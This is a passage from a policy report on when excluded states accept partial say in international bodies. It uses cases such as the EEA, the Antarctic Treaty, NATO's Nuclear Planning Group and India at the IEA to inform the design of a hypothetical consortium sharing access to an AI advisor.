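Some of the scientific objections may be sincere. A test requiring a station and a strong publication record could exclude both applicants. But the consultative parties did not apply that test to Brazil or India, and promoted Ecuador despite its modest research.

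Politics explains the deadlock better. Belarus has supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which is a consultative party. In 2024 Ukraine and 17 other parties blocked Belarus, according to the National Antarctic Scientific Center's *The Antarctic Treaty blocked the political initiatives of the Russian Federation*, a Ukrainian government account. According to the final report of that year's meeting in Kochi, India, many parties did not think agreement was possible "under current political circumstances".

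Russia's objection to Canada appears to be partly about Belarus. Klaus Dodds, an expert on Antarctic politics, told CBC in 2025 that Russia was blocking Canada because it wanted Belarus promoted at the same time. Canada has meanwhile tried to strengthen its case. It joined the council of national Antarctic programme managers in 2022, and its navy began its first deployment to the Southern Ocean in January 2025, as Diplomatic Courier reported. More research might answer the scientific objection, but it would not get Belarus promoted.

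The parties again failed to agree on Canada's or Belarus's application at Milan in 2025, according to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communique* (2025). At Hiroshima in May 2026, the Japanese hosts urged them to judge each application on its own merits rather than as part of a package. The parties still reached no consensus on Canada or Belarus, or on Türkiye, which had strong support and seemed close to success in private negotiations. A procedural problem delayed Colombia's application. The parties expect to reconsider the requests at Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027.

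Shibata worries that the wording from Kochi will set a dangerous precedent, because a consultative party could use it against any applicant it accused of violating the UN Charter. The same standard would not apply to existing consultative parties such as Russia, which has kept its seat and veto throughout the war. But Ukraine understandably refuses to give a veto to a state that is helping its attacker. As a compromise, Shibata proposes limiting the precedent to cases like this one, in which an applicant actively assists one consultative party's aggression against another.

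As at ITER, a single member can hold up an applicant over an unrelated dispute. The consensus rule also gives members a reason to be wary of well-qualified applicants, since each state promoted can then block future decisions. Under a two-thirds rule, Canada would need the support of 20 of the 29 consultative parties, and Russia and China could not stop it by themselves. Belarus would still fail if the 18 parties that opposed it in 2024 did so again.

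A consortium that wanted its lower tier to lead to full membership could adopt a similar majority rule, or let an independent panel decide whether an applicant had met published criteria. Belarus has been waiting for seven years, so the consortium could also set a normal length for the wait, as CERN does for its pre-membership stage. If the consortium required unanimity instead, one hostile member could deny a vote to an associate member that had spent years paying for the AI advisor and building its own expertise.

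## Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein in EU law-making

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have adopted much of the European Union's law for three decades without a vote on it, largely by choice. The *Agreement on the European Economic Area* (EEA), which took effect on 1 January 1994, makes them part of the EU's single market. Their goods, services, workers and capital can move within it on nearly the same terms as those of the 27 EU members. In return, they have to keep their law aligned with the EU's in the fields the agreement covers, which exclude the EU's common policies on farming and fisheries.

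The three states keep adopting new EU law. A Joint Committee of the two sides adds new acts to the EEA Agreement almost every month, according to the Norwegian parliament's guide *The Norwegian Parliament and the EEA Agreement*. The agreement covered just over 1,800 acts when the parties signed it in 1992 and 7,831 at the end of 2023. Many of the additions are minor technical updates, so the burden has grown more slowly than the number of acts.

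These figures come from EØS-utvalget's *Norge og EØS* (2024), the second of two reviews that the Norwegian government commissioned from independent committees. The first was the EEA Review Committee's *Outside and Inside* (2012). It found that Norway had adopted about three-quarters of all EU legislation, counting its other agreements with the EU, and had implemented it better than many EU members had. It also found that about 170 of Norway's 600 statutes contained EU law.

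Norway also pays, although the agreement has no formal membership fee. The EEA Review Committee put the cost of Norway's ties with the EU at about 5 billion kroner in 2010, or 3.4 billion after subtracting what Norwegians got back from EU programmes. The 5 billion includes grants to poorer EU members, contributions to research and other programmes, and Norway's own administrative costs.

### From the first draft to the final vote

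The three states have more opportunities to take part than most outside states have at CERN or the Arctic Council, but their influence varies greatly between stages.

| Stage | What the three states can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission drafts a law | Send experts to its groups and lend it staff | The Commission |
| The Council and the European Parliament negotiate | Send written comments and lobby | EU governments and members of the Parliament |
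| The Commission adds detailed rules | Sit in the committees that review them, without a vote | The Commission, after EU members have given their opinion |
| EU agencies give advice and apply the rules | Sit in many of them, without a vote | The agency or the Commission |
| The Joint Committee adds the law to the EEA | Ask for changes, or refuse | Both sides, by agreement |

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have the most influence at the start of EU law-making. When the Commission, the EU's executive, starts drafting a law in a field covered by the EEA Agreement, Article 99 obliges it to consult experts from the three states in the same way as experts from EU members. The Commission has about 600 expert groups, and some 400 may matter to the three states. Norway takes part in around 300, and Iceland and Liechtenstein in 175 to 200 each. Their experts can explain a national problem before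 the Commission has committed itself to a text, but they normally leave the room if the group votes.

The three governments can also lend civil servants to the Commission as seconded national experts, which the Liechtenstein-Institut, a research institute, lists among their legal rights. Seconded experts work for the Commission, so they cannot act as their government's delegates. As with staff posts at CERN, much of the benefit comes from what they learn and whom they meet. The 2024 review seems to have valued secondment for the same reason, since it recommended organising recruitment better, extending secondment to more sectors and making it part of a long-term plan to build expertise in Norway's ministries.

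Once the Commission has a proposal, it must send the three states a copy, and either side can ask to discuss it in the Joint Committee. The three, all members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), can also submit joint position papers called EEA EFTA Comments. These go to the Commission, the Parliament and the governments chairing the Council (EFTA, 2024). In September 2023, the three asked the EU to add aluminium and synthetic graphite to its lists of critical or strategic raw materials. They have sent more comments over the past decade, but EØS-utvalget found it hard to tell how far anyone took them into account.

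Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein lose most of their influence when a proposal reaches the Council, where EU governments vote, and the European Parliament. They have no seat in either. The Council negotiates mostly behind closed doors, and the final compromise can differ greatly from the draft that their experts discussed. EFTA acknowledges that its members have little influence at this point. They can still lobby, but they need to supply exact wording in time and find EU members that want the same thing. Norway has sometimes sent its official position only after the EU had adopted the law. EØS-utvalget also doubted that Norway could trade goodwill in one field for concessions in another, observing that nobody asks for Norway's opinion when 27 governments are balancing a compromise.

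The expert groups are also becoming a less reliable way for the three states to influence EU law-making. EU leaders and the Parliament now start more initiatives themselves, and some proposals go to negotiation with little preparatory work in the groups.

After a law passes, the Commission often fills in the details under powers the law gives it, and committees of national officials review its drafts. Experts from the three states attend without a vote, and in some cases may join only the working groups below the committee. These detailed rules make up most of the law in the EEA Agreement, and a small technical change can affect a whole industry.

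Norway also participates in 32 of the EU's 48 agencies, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Committee's main findings, assessments and recommendations*, the English summary of the 2024 review. *Third State participation in EU agencies*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, describes the underlying bargain, in which non-member states can help shape agencies' decisions if they accept ways of making those decisions binding on them. This arrangement goes furthest at the European Data Protection Board, where regulators from the three states have every right except a vote and the board can issue them binding orders. Iceland in particular was uneasy about this, and the parties declared that it would set no precedent.

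Outside experts could similarly help draft a consortium's list of harms, but the members' ministers might later bargain away an entry the experts had added.

### The right to refuse

The three states have something close to a veto once the EU has adopted a law. The law binds them only after the Joint Committee adds it to the EEA Agreement, which requires the consent of both the EU and the three states. The three must agree on a common position, so any one of them can keep a law out for all. For example, Norway wanted to include a directive against discrimination at work, but Iceland and Liechtenstein did not. The EU accepted the directive's exclusion, and Norway adopted its rules independently.

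Under Article 102, refusing a law can lead to the suspension of part of the agreement. Suppose Iceland refused a banking law that already applied in the EU, and the dispute went to the Joint Committee on 1 March 2027. The committee would have until 1 September to find a solution, such as accepting Iceland's existing rules as equivalent. If it failed, the part of the agreement that the new law affected would be provisionally suspended six months later, on 1 March 2028. The detailed rules that let banks do business across the border would then stop applying, though banks would keep rights they had already acquired and the agreement's basic principles would remain in force.

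If the three states refuse a new law, they and the EU can agree to keep the old rules in force instead of suspending the affected part of the agreement. This requires the EU's consent, so in practice the EU decides whether a refusal leads to suspension. It may hesitate to let that happen, since its own firms would suffer too. The parties could also disagree about how much of the agreement a new law affects, and they have no joint court to decide.

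No dispute has ever led to suspension. The EU began the procedure over a money-laundering directive in 2002, and later over a directive on the free movement of EU citizens, because it thought the three states were taking too long to adopt them. The states eventually adopted both. According to the EEA Review Committee, refusal had been proposed for only 17 of more than 6,000 new acts by the beginning of 2012.

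Norway has openly refused one law, the EU's third postal directive. The government announced its decision in 2011 and spent the rest of the year seeking exemptions. In 2012 the EU warned that it would have to consider suspension, but it never began the procedure. The Norwegian government that took office in 2013 was willing to accept the directive. The episode shows that a refusal can hold for at least two years without punishment, but not how the EU would respond if the law mattered more to it.

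Delay has been the more common form of resistance. Norway has held off adopting EU rules on bank deposit guarantees for years without openly refusing them. At the end of 2023, 472 acts were waiting to enter the agreement, some because they were politically awkward and others because officials could not keep up. Maroš Šefčovič, the Commission vice-president responsible for relations with Norway, asked the three states in January 2023 to speed up. Norway's foreign minister has said that the EU increasingly links the backlog to other issues.

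Switzerland, which is outside the EEA, has faced this kind of pressure. After talks on a broader agreement with the EU stalled, the EU stopped updating the medical device rules it had agreed with Switzerland, which made it harder for Swiss manufacturers to sell in the EU. Switzerland also lost its place in ITER during this period.

An AI advisor consortium could give its associate members a similar right. If the members banned the use of the AI advisor's answers in commercial drug research, an associate could reject the ban and, after a year of talks, lose access to the AI advisor on medical questions only. That would be a serious penalty, but much milder than losing all access.

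### A failure over eggs and a success over gas

In 2022 the Commission proposed moving a rule on the shelf life of eggs from its marketing rules to its hygiene rules. The EEA Agreement covers only the hygiene rules, so the move would require Norwegian producers to shorten the shelf life of their eggs to no more than 28 days. The Commission's reason was salmonella, but Norway does not have the same problem with it.

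Norway used nearly every channel available to influence the rule. Its food safety authority raised the country's concern several times in an expert group, and its health and agriculture ministers wrote to the responsible EU commissioner. Norwegians also sent 60 per cent of the 35 responses to the public consultation. The EU still adopted the rule that December. Few other countries seem to have shared Norway's concern, and EØS-utvalget found that a purely Norwegian interest can hardly prevail in the EU's legislative bodies. Norway then sought a special provision on eggs in the EEA version of the rule.

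That approach had worked for gas. When the Joint Committee added the EU's third gas market directive to the EEA Agreement in 2017, Norway won several exemptions. One excluded the gas plant at Melkøya, in the far north, from the directive's definition of a liquefied natural gas facility. Others covered Jæren, Ryfylke and Hordaland in the west. These exemptions changed the directive as it applied to Norway, but not as it applied within the EU. They covered only a few places and probably cost EU firms little, which would have made them easier to grant.

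Such exemptions are rare. EØS-utvalget tried to list the ones Norway had won over the past decade, but none of the foreign ministry, Norway's mission in Brussels and EFTA's secretariat had a record of them. An earlier count found changes in about 15 per cent of the Joint Committee's decisions from 2005 to 2014, but did not separate political concessions from technical adjustments. The Norwegian Government's white paper *Norway's options within the framework of its agreements with the EU* advised that persuading the EU before it adopts a law usually works better than asking for changes afterwards.

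The gas case is an exception to that advice. It suggests that an associate member of a consortium might realistically ask for the AI advisor to apply a stricter guardrail to questions about the associate's power grid. The full members would be more likely to agree to this than to accept the same limit on questions about their own grids.

### What the reviews found

The two Norwegian reviews differ somewhat on how much Norway can influence the EU. In 2012 the EEA Review Committee concluded that Norway had no significant influence on EU decisions that directly affected it. It thought Norway could gain far more by using the freedom EU laws leave governments in implementing them. In 2024 EØS-utvalget reported that officials who had lobbied the EU rated their chances of influencing it as good if Norway chose its priorities early, committed enough staff and argued its case well.

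Those officials were judging their own work, so they may have been too optimistic. But the public record may omit some successes, because a government that quietly wins a concession has reason not to advertise it. Neither review could measure influence directly.

Egeberg and Trondal (2014), cited in the second review, found that Norwegian ministry officials in the expert groups saw themselves more as independent experts than as representatives of Norway, and received few instructions from their superiors. This may help them to be heard, since the groups value expertise more than nationality. But officials without instructions may improve a law and still not advance their government's aims.

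Participation also takes a lot of staff. Norway's mission to the EU is its largest abroad, with more than fifty people, and employees of its food safety authority attend over 200 EU meetings a year. Some officials told the 2024 committee that they faced a "tsunami" of new rules and might no longer have time to influence the next ones. A poorer state with the same rights could lack the staff to use most of them.

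Norway can still argue in court about what a law means after adopting it. Over roughly ten years it submitted written arguments in about 50 cases at the EFTA Court, which rules on EEA law for the three states, and in 48 at the EU's Court of Justice. Since 2021 the Court of Justice has also let Norway intervene when the Commission sues an EU member in a field the EEA agreement covers.

Both reviews criticised the EEA's effect on democracy. The first said that Norway accepts having no vote in return for the benefits of European integration, and found that the arrangement discouraged debate at home. From 1992 to 2011, Norway's parliament voted on 287 EU matters and approved 265 of them unanimously. Parliament has never blocked an act that the Joint Committee had agreed to. Lise Rye, a historian who served on the first committee, told Norwegian SciTech News that from a purely democratic perspective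 the EEA seemed inferior both to the old trade agreement and to full membership. Norway made more of its own rules under the trade agreement, and would help make the common rules if it were a member.

The second review called the lack of political influence a growing problem. It shared the first review's conclusion that the agreement had produced "a surplus in benefits, but a deficit in co-determination". In the University of Oslo's *EØS-utredningene i 2012 og 2024* (2024), Fredrik Sejersted, who chaired the first committee, summed up the second committee's findings as more of the same.

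### Why the arrangement has lasted

Access to the EU market is worth a great deal to Norway. Civita's *Hvorfor bør Norge søke medlemskap i EU* (2024), a think-tank paper in favour of joining the EU, reports that 72.2 per cent of Norway's mainland exports, which exclude oil and gas, went to Europe in 2022. The first review found that the agreement had contributed to growth and employment, although it could not separate the effect from that of oil and other causes. When the second review appeared, foreign minister Espen Barth Eide emphasised that the agreement offered Norwegians more advantages than a less binding one would.

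This access is also fairly secure. Either side must give a year's notice to end the agreement, and Norwegian firms can enforce their rights in court.

The EU's laws have also suited Norway reasonably well. EØS-utvalget attributed the small number of conflicts mainly to similar interests and priorities. EU members' own firms and citizens are subject to the same laws, so a law that would hurt a Norwegian shipping company would usually hurt Greek or Danish ones too, and their governments can vote against it. Outside states could not count on this protection in an AI advisor consortium, because its members could adopt a rule that limited only what outsiders might ask, without harming any member.

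Norwegians have also never agreed on an alternative. Voters rejected EU membership in 1972 and 1994. The EEA Review Committee found that the EEA was the first choice of only two parties but the second choice of most others, which allowed parties that disagreed about membership to govern together. Polls have shown a fairly clear and stable majority for the agreement. Supporters of EU membership and supporters of looser ties can both accept it because each side fears that reopening the question would lead to something worse.

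The three states can also apply for full membership, as any European state can, but every EU member would have to agree. Austria, Finland and Sweden helped to negotiate the EEA Agreement and joined the EU in 1995, a year after the agreement took effect. The states that most wanted a vote therefore joined the EU early, which is one reason why those that remain outside have accepted not having one. Their acceptance is weak evidence that states that could never become full members would tolerate the same terms.

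The arrangement may become harder to sustain. Riekeles and Folkman argued in a 2025 report for Norsk Industri, a Norwegian industry federation, that many of the assumptions behind the agreement no longer hold. The EU increasingly combines market rules with security and industrial policy, which the agreement was not designed to cover. Norway therefore finds it harder to tell which new laws it must adopt, and may be left out of measures that affect its firms.

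### Iceland's referendum in 2026

Iceland has come closer to leaving the arrangement since 1994 than either of its partners. It applied to join the EU in 2009, after the financial crisis devastated its economy, but a Eurosceptic government froze the talks in 2013. The current government of Social Democrat Kristrún Frostadóttir asked voters whether to resume them.

Icelanders voted against EU membership talks by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent on 29 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland votes against EU membership talks* (2026). More than 80 per cent of eligible voters took part. Prime Minister Frostadóttir, who had campaigned for a yes, confirmed that her government would not reopen talks before its term ends in 2028 (The Brussels Times' *Iceland's prime minister calls EU rejection 'victory for democracy'* (2026)). Iceland's place in the EEA is expected to stay as it is.

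Ynetnews' *Iceland votes against reopening talks to join European Union* (2026) reported that the campaign focused on sovereignty, fishing rights, the economy and security. Membership would give Iceland a small share in EU decisions but would bring its fisheries under a common policy that the EEA Agreement leaves out, which helps explain why a vote in the EU might not appeal to Icelanders. Some may dislike the EEA and still prefer it to membership, and nearly half wanted at least to find out what terms the EU would offer, so the result does not mean that most Icelanders are content to adopt laws they cannot vote on.

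## When excluded states accept partial voice and when they do not

Norway has accepted the EEA's terms for three decades, while Malaysia campaigned at the UN against the Antarctic Treaty and Palestine still seeks full UN membership. Researchers have two main explanations for why some states settle for partial voice and others do not. Psychologists have found that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if somebody listened to them first, so partial voice might satisfy a state even when it changes little. Scholars of bargaining expect states to care more about what they get, and to settle for a lesser seat when they have no better alternative. The first explanation implies that a consortium should listen carefully to outside states, and the second that it only has to offer them more than they could get elsewhere.

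### What being heard does for people

The best-known experiment on this question is by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. They gave 179 students a work task with a goal for how much to complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

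The students' sense of control over the goal explained only part of this difference. Lind and colleagues concluded that people value a hearing partly because they take it as a sign that the group respects them. Students also thought the procedure was fairer when the experimenter gave them relevant information about the task. This favours giving an outside state papers and a chance to speak early, as in the European Commission's expert groups, over briefing it after the members have decided.

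Being heard can also backfire. In experiments on unequal pay in the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger found that voice usually made people more content with a poor outcome, but people who spoke up to no effect could end up more resentful than those who had never had the chance. In experiments published in 1979, Folger and three colleagues found this frustration among participants who learned that their peers also thought the outcome unfair. Later researchers have found the frustration less often than the benefit of being heard, so it seems to need particular conditions. Diplomats easily meet those conditions because they talk to one another. If five associate members each objected to the queue for an AI advisor, they would soon learn that the full members had ignored all five.

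*An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reports that a fair outcome does more to make people satisfied with a decision, while a fair procedure does more to improve their opinion of the institution that made it. In the 45 samples reviewed, procedure mattered most to people who had received bad outcomes. A state that got useful answers from the AI advisor might therefore care little about how the members ran the queue until they refused a question it urgently needed answered.

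### Whether the public cares about an equal say

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) tested similar ideas in a survey experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. The survey covered the UN's work on security, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis. Some participants read one favourable sentence about an organisation, such as that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

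All six favourable descriptions raised confidence when the researchers combined the three subjects.

| What respondents read about the organisation | Rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| It strengthens democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | 0.460 |
| It makes decisions openly | 0.425 |
| It distributes benefits equally | 0.383 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.368 |
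| It gives countries an equal say | 0.256 |

These effects are modest but not trivial. The largest is about the size of the gap between the control group's confidence in the UN's security work and its confidence in the IMF. Dellmuth and colleagues think the experiment understates the real effects, because people learn about an organisation repeatedly over years and react more strongly to bad news than to good.

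An equal say had the smallest effect on public confidence, which is encouraging for a consortium that intends to withhold votes. Openness had a larger effect and takes no voting power from members. However, respondents in the United States and Germany had little to gain from an equal say, since their countries already have more influence than most. The survey also did not ask how people would feel if their own country had no vote at all. Results also varied by subject. For the IMF, every description except equal say raised confidence, while on climate change none had a statistically significant effect.

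A second experiment examined what happens when an organisation gains power over its own members. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, showed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States one of four versions of a climate agreement, assigned at random. Countries decided either by consensus or by majority, and their decisions either took effect automatically or had to be ratified by each national parliament.

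Neither change had a significant average effect on how legitimate people thought the arrangement was, even though respondents understood that majority voting and automatic implementation would cost their country control. Those most interested in international politics even saw the arrangement as more legitimate when it had more authority. Legitimacy depended more on whether people thought the arrangement worked well and followed good procedures.

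Anderson and colleagues asked about countries that would keep a vote, even if others could outvote them. Their result suggests that ordinary citizens may tolerate a loss of national control, but it does not show whether they would tolerate having no vote.

### From people to governments

These findings apply to governments only in part. Governments answer to publics, and the officials who attend meetings can feel respected or slighted. Elites, like ordinary citizens, tend to see an international organisation as more legitimate when they are satisfied with how democratic, effective and fair it is. An ambassador who gets the papers late and speaks last may well send home a hostile report.

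But a government can check what happened to its advice much better than a student in a laboratory can. Its officials can compare a draft with the final text, as Norway's did over eggs, and remember the result for years. A hearing that changes nothing is therefore less likely to satisfy a government for long. Governments also have tactical reasons to complain or stay silent. They may call the procedure unfair to get better terms even when they are content with their seat, or say nothing when they are furious because they need the benefits.

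The biggest difference is that the students had no alternative to the experimenter, while a state may have an alternative to the consortium. The argument from bargaining power starts from that possibility.

### The argument from bargaining power

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), argues that international institutions adjust to dissatisfied states when those states have good outside options. In his comparison, an institution whose members could get the same thing elsewhere has to renegotiate with them, just as a firm with competitors has to treat its customers well. An institution without competitors can leave its rules unchanged for decades, even if many members are unhappy.

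Lipscy mainly contrasts the World Bank with the IMF. A country that wants to give development aid can do without the World Bank because it has many other channels, including its own aid agency. Handling a financial crisis, by contrast, favours a single lender, because it takes a lot of money at short notice, oversight of many countries, and an institution that can take the blame for harsh conditions. In the early 1980s Japan, by then the world's second-largest economy, demanded more votes, more posts and more recognition of its economic ideas in both institutions, and threatened to withhold money. The World Bank met these demands much faster than the IMF did.

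To illustrate the theory, suppose that associate membership of a consortium is worth 10 to a state and that its best alternative is worth 6. The state may resent having no vote, but the members can ignore its threat to leave because leaving would make it worse off. If a rival AI then raises the value of the alternative to 12, the members have to improve their offer by at least 2 to keep the state. They will do so only if losing the state would hurt them more than making the concession.

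A state's acceptance is therefore a poor measure of how satisfied it is with its terms. In the first case, the state stays because it would lose 4 by leaving, and it would still stay if the members made its terms a little worse.

In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) examine what happens when dissatisfied states use one international body to challenge another. They consider an outside option necessary but not sufficient for a successful challenge. If the challengers can credibly threaten to use it and nobody blocks reform, they expect the existing body to adapt. If its members do not believe the threat, or some can veto reform, the challengers may move to another body or create one. Powerful states find this easier than weak ones, whose challenges may remain symbolic for a long time.

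In an example from energy policy, the German government, supported by Denmark and Spain, thought the International Energy Agency (IEA) was too attached to fossil fuels to promote renewable energy properly. In January 2009, despite resistance from the United States and the IEA's secretariat, 75 states signed up to a new International Renewable Energy Agency. Four years later the new agency had well over 100 signatories, including the United States and nearly every other IEA member, and the IEA had become more positive about renewables. Germany, Denmark and Spain were voting members of the IEA, but they still needed a rival body to change the IEA's course.

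States can also have leverage because an institution needs their cooperation. The UN Security Council used to decide in private whom to put on its terrorism sanctions list, and it needed a consensus to take anybody off. The EU's Court of Justice then ruled against the EU's sanctions on a man named Kadi because he had not had a fair hearing, which meant European governments might become unable to enforce the list. The Council created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal, and from June 2011 it needed a consensus to reject her recommendation to remove someone. By 2013, 26 people had come off the list through this process and only three requests had failed, according to Morse and Keohane. Most EU states had no seat on the Council at the time, but they had a say because the Council could not enforce its decisions without them. A consortium that relied on other countries to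 enforce its rules on AI chips might be in a similar position.

Some cases do not fit the theory well. In 1984 the United States threatened to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, unless it gave large contributors more say. UNESCO refused and the United States left. Lipscy dates serious reform to 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years. The other members did not concede quickly, even though the exit was credible and expensive for the agency.

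Even the World Bank has become less flexible. INET's *Why the World Bank's Governance Reform Is Stuck* (2025) reports that a 2018 reform shifted only half a percentage point of the votes and a 2020 review shifted none. The United States does not want China to gain a larger share, and Japan, once the dissatisfied newcomer, does not want China to overtake it. China has many other ways to lend to developing countries, so by Lipscy's argument it should have gained more votes. Members seem willing to risk an institution's relevance rather than strengthen a rival.

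### West Germany and the Nuclear Planning Group

In the 1960s, NATO had to decide how much say allies without nuclear weapons should have over weapons that might be used to defend them or might explode on their territory. West Germany cared most. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and a war with the Soviet Union would probably have begun on its soil. Some of its forces could carry American warheads, but the United States kept custody of them.

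Thomas Hughes, who headed the US State Department's intelligence bureau, described West Germany as the only ally that had actively and consistently sought a wider nuclear role. France and Britain had satisfied the same wish by building their own weapons. Hughes thought the Germans wanted security above all, but also status, though they were reserved about saying so. He considered a German bomb very unlikely, so West Germany's outside option was poor.

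American officials considered two solutions. The first, which they called the "hardware" solution, was to give allies a share in a nuclear force. The most developed plan was for a fleet of ships carrying American missiles, with crews from several countries. The members would own the fleet jointly, but the United States would keep a veto over firing. The second solution was consultation, which would give allies information and a part in planning but no share in the weapons.

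The allies never agreed on the fleet, and the Soviet Union objected to any arrangement that brought West Germany close to control of nuclear weapons. By 1966 the two superpowers were also negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On 18 October, Secretary of State Dean Rusk decided to offer the Soviets wording that ruled out the hardware solution before raising it with the Germans. He saw no point in upsetting the allies until he knew that Moscow was serious. The United States would still have consulted them on any text, but by the time West Germany had its say, its preferred option would already have been disappearing.

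That December NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group. Its defence ministers first met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy had permanent seats, other allies took turns in the rest, and France stayed out.

West Germany learned about American weapons and plans that the United States had previously kept from it, and it also helped to write policy. The guidelines NATO adopted in 1969 on the first use of tactical nuclear weapons drew heavily on a draft by Britain and West Germany. The allies also agreed that, in a crisis, the views of the countries most directly affected should carry special weight, including countries that were the proposed targets or launch sites for the weapons. Consultation would take place only if time and circumstances allowed, and the American president still made the final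 decision about American weapons.

The uncertainty about consultation in a crisis was partly deliberate. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a study of NATO's Cold War debates, explains that the alliance wanted to consult its non-nuclear members properly without giving them a veto, because a veto might have made its threats less credible to the Soviet Union. To preserve unity, NATO kept the procedure vague, so each government could believe it would have as much say as it needed. That vagueness would almost certainly have caused problems in a war.

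Consultation through the Nuclear Planning Group helped end West Germany's pursuit of a share in a nuclear force, and the country signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969. A new government in Bonn also wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc and was less interested in nuclear hardware. The treaty had also ruled out the alternative to consultation. Alberque (2017) found that the United States and the Soviet Union worded it so that NATO's existing arrangements could continue while non-nuclear states had less chance of acquiring weapons.

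It did not settle who would decide in a war, or end German worries about American policy. In 1977 Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly questioned whether American arms talks with the Soviet Union took enough account of European security. In a 2025 policy brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations, Karl-Heinz Kamp argued that NATO needed to discuss again the principles for using nuclear weapons, and that its Cold War rules for consultation could be a starting point.

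The case suggests that a state can accept partial voice even on questions of its own survival, provided that the voice is serious and comes with something the state badly needs. West Germany had American protection, a permanent seat, secret information and a role in the drafting. An observer at the Arctic Council has nothing comparable. But West Germany and the United States also shared an enemy, and each had strong reasons to keep the other satisfied. The members of an AI advisor consortium might instead regard some outside states as the enemy.

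### India and the International Energy Agency

Governments created the IEA in 1974, after the first oil shock, mainly to help oil-importing countries cope with supply interruptions. Members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports and may release them together in an emergency. Only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, can join. As large consumers emerged outside the OECD, the agency created a lesser status called association. India became an association country in March 2017.

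Association gave India much of what a technical ministry would want, including data, training, joint studies and a place in many of the agency's meetings. It did not give India a vote on the Governing Board or a part in the system for sharing oil in an emergency. In January 2021 India and the IEA signed a strategic partnership meant to bring them closer. India formally requested full membership in October 2023, and in February 2024 the members' ministers agreed to begin discussions.

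Association no longer matched India's position in the energy market. India is the world's third-largest oil consumer, and its demand is growing while that of many members is flat or falling. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the ministers in 2024 that the agency would benefit if India played a larger part in it. Japan similarly complained to the IMF and the World Bank in the 1980s that its standing did not reflect its weight. India was partly seeking status, but an equal seat would also give it a say in when members released stocks, and so some influence over the price it pays for oil.

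India has other options. It helped found the International Solar Alliance, whose headquarters are near Delhi, and it can coordinate oil releases with other governments without the IEA. In November 2021 it agreed to release five million barrels from its reserves alongside the United States, China, Japan and others. The agency also needs India if it is to speak for the world's oil consumers. India therefore has a much stronger bargaining position than most association countries.

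India was still an association country of the IEA at the beginning of 2026, more than two years after it asked for full membership. The first obstacle is that the treaty limits membership to OECD countries. India is not in the OECD, and the members would have to agree unanimously to change the rule. India's oil stocks were also too small. The IEA estimated in 2024 that they covered 66 days of net imports, below the required 90.

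Giving India votes is harder still, because part of each member's voting weight reflects how much oil it used in 1973. India would expect a share that reflected its consumption today, which would reduce the other members' influence. Morse and Keohane quote a description of the agency's membership rules and procedures as "frozen in time". India's case fits their account of a credible challenger that faces members with a veto, although those members can block India without openly opposing it, by leaving the rules unchanged.

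China, by contrast, has had the same status since 2015 and has made no comparable public request for full membership. It may value the agency's data but not want to accept obligations on oil stocks or share sensitive information. Two large states with the same rights can want different things, so it is risky to expect a single lower tier to suit every excluded state.

India also came to want more after association brought it closer to the IEA. By then its ministries had learned how the agency worked and what members could do that India could not. If a consortium offers a state associate membership to postpone its demand for votes, it may only be preparing that state to make the demand later.

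### A rival organisation in Shanghai

States that dislike the terms of Western-led AI bodies now have an alternative to join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries in all.

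WAICO's appeal lies partly in whom it admits. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen international AI bodies and agreements a month before the signing. Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI tend to require shared democratic values and focus on rights and safety. China designed WAICO to admit any sovereign state without such a test and to focus on development. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as the kind of new body Morse and Keohane describe, one that contests the rules of existing bodies.

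So far the organisation is a better alternative as a forum than as a source of AI. When Guey and colleagues wrote, it had no budget or voting rules, and the reports of the signing do not mention a jointly owned AI system. Joining it also does not stop a state from seeking a seat elsewhere. Brazil and Pakistan, for example, are both associate members of CERN. A consortium would face real pressure only if the organisation, or China itself, offered outsiders an AI advisor nearly as good as the consortium's.

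### Conditions for acceptance

States accept partial voice most readily when it comes with a benefit they value and can rely on. Norway had access to the EU single market and West Germany had American protection, and neither had to argue for its benefit every year. But they may have accepted partial voice because they depended on those benefits. France also valued American protection, but it could afford its own nuclear weapons and never joined the Nuclear Planning Group. If dependence explains acceptance, outside states may leave a consortium as soon as they have an alternative, however generous the terms.

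It also helps to consult outsiders while the decision is still open, and to give them the information they need. The experiment with the 179 students supports this most directly, and the guidelines that West Germany helped draft are consistent with it. But nobody has run such an experiment on governments, and West Germany's acceptance has several other explanations. Consultation that never changes anything may even do harm, if Folger's results apply to diplomats.

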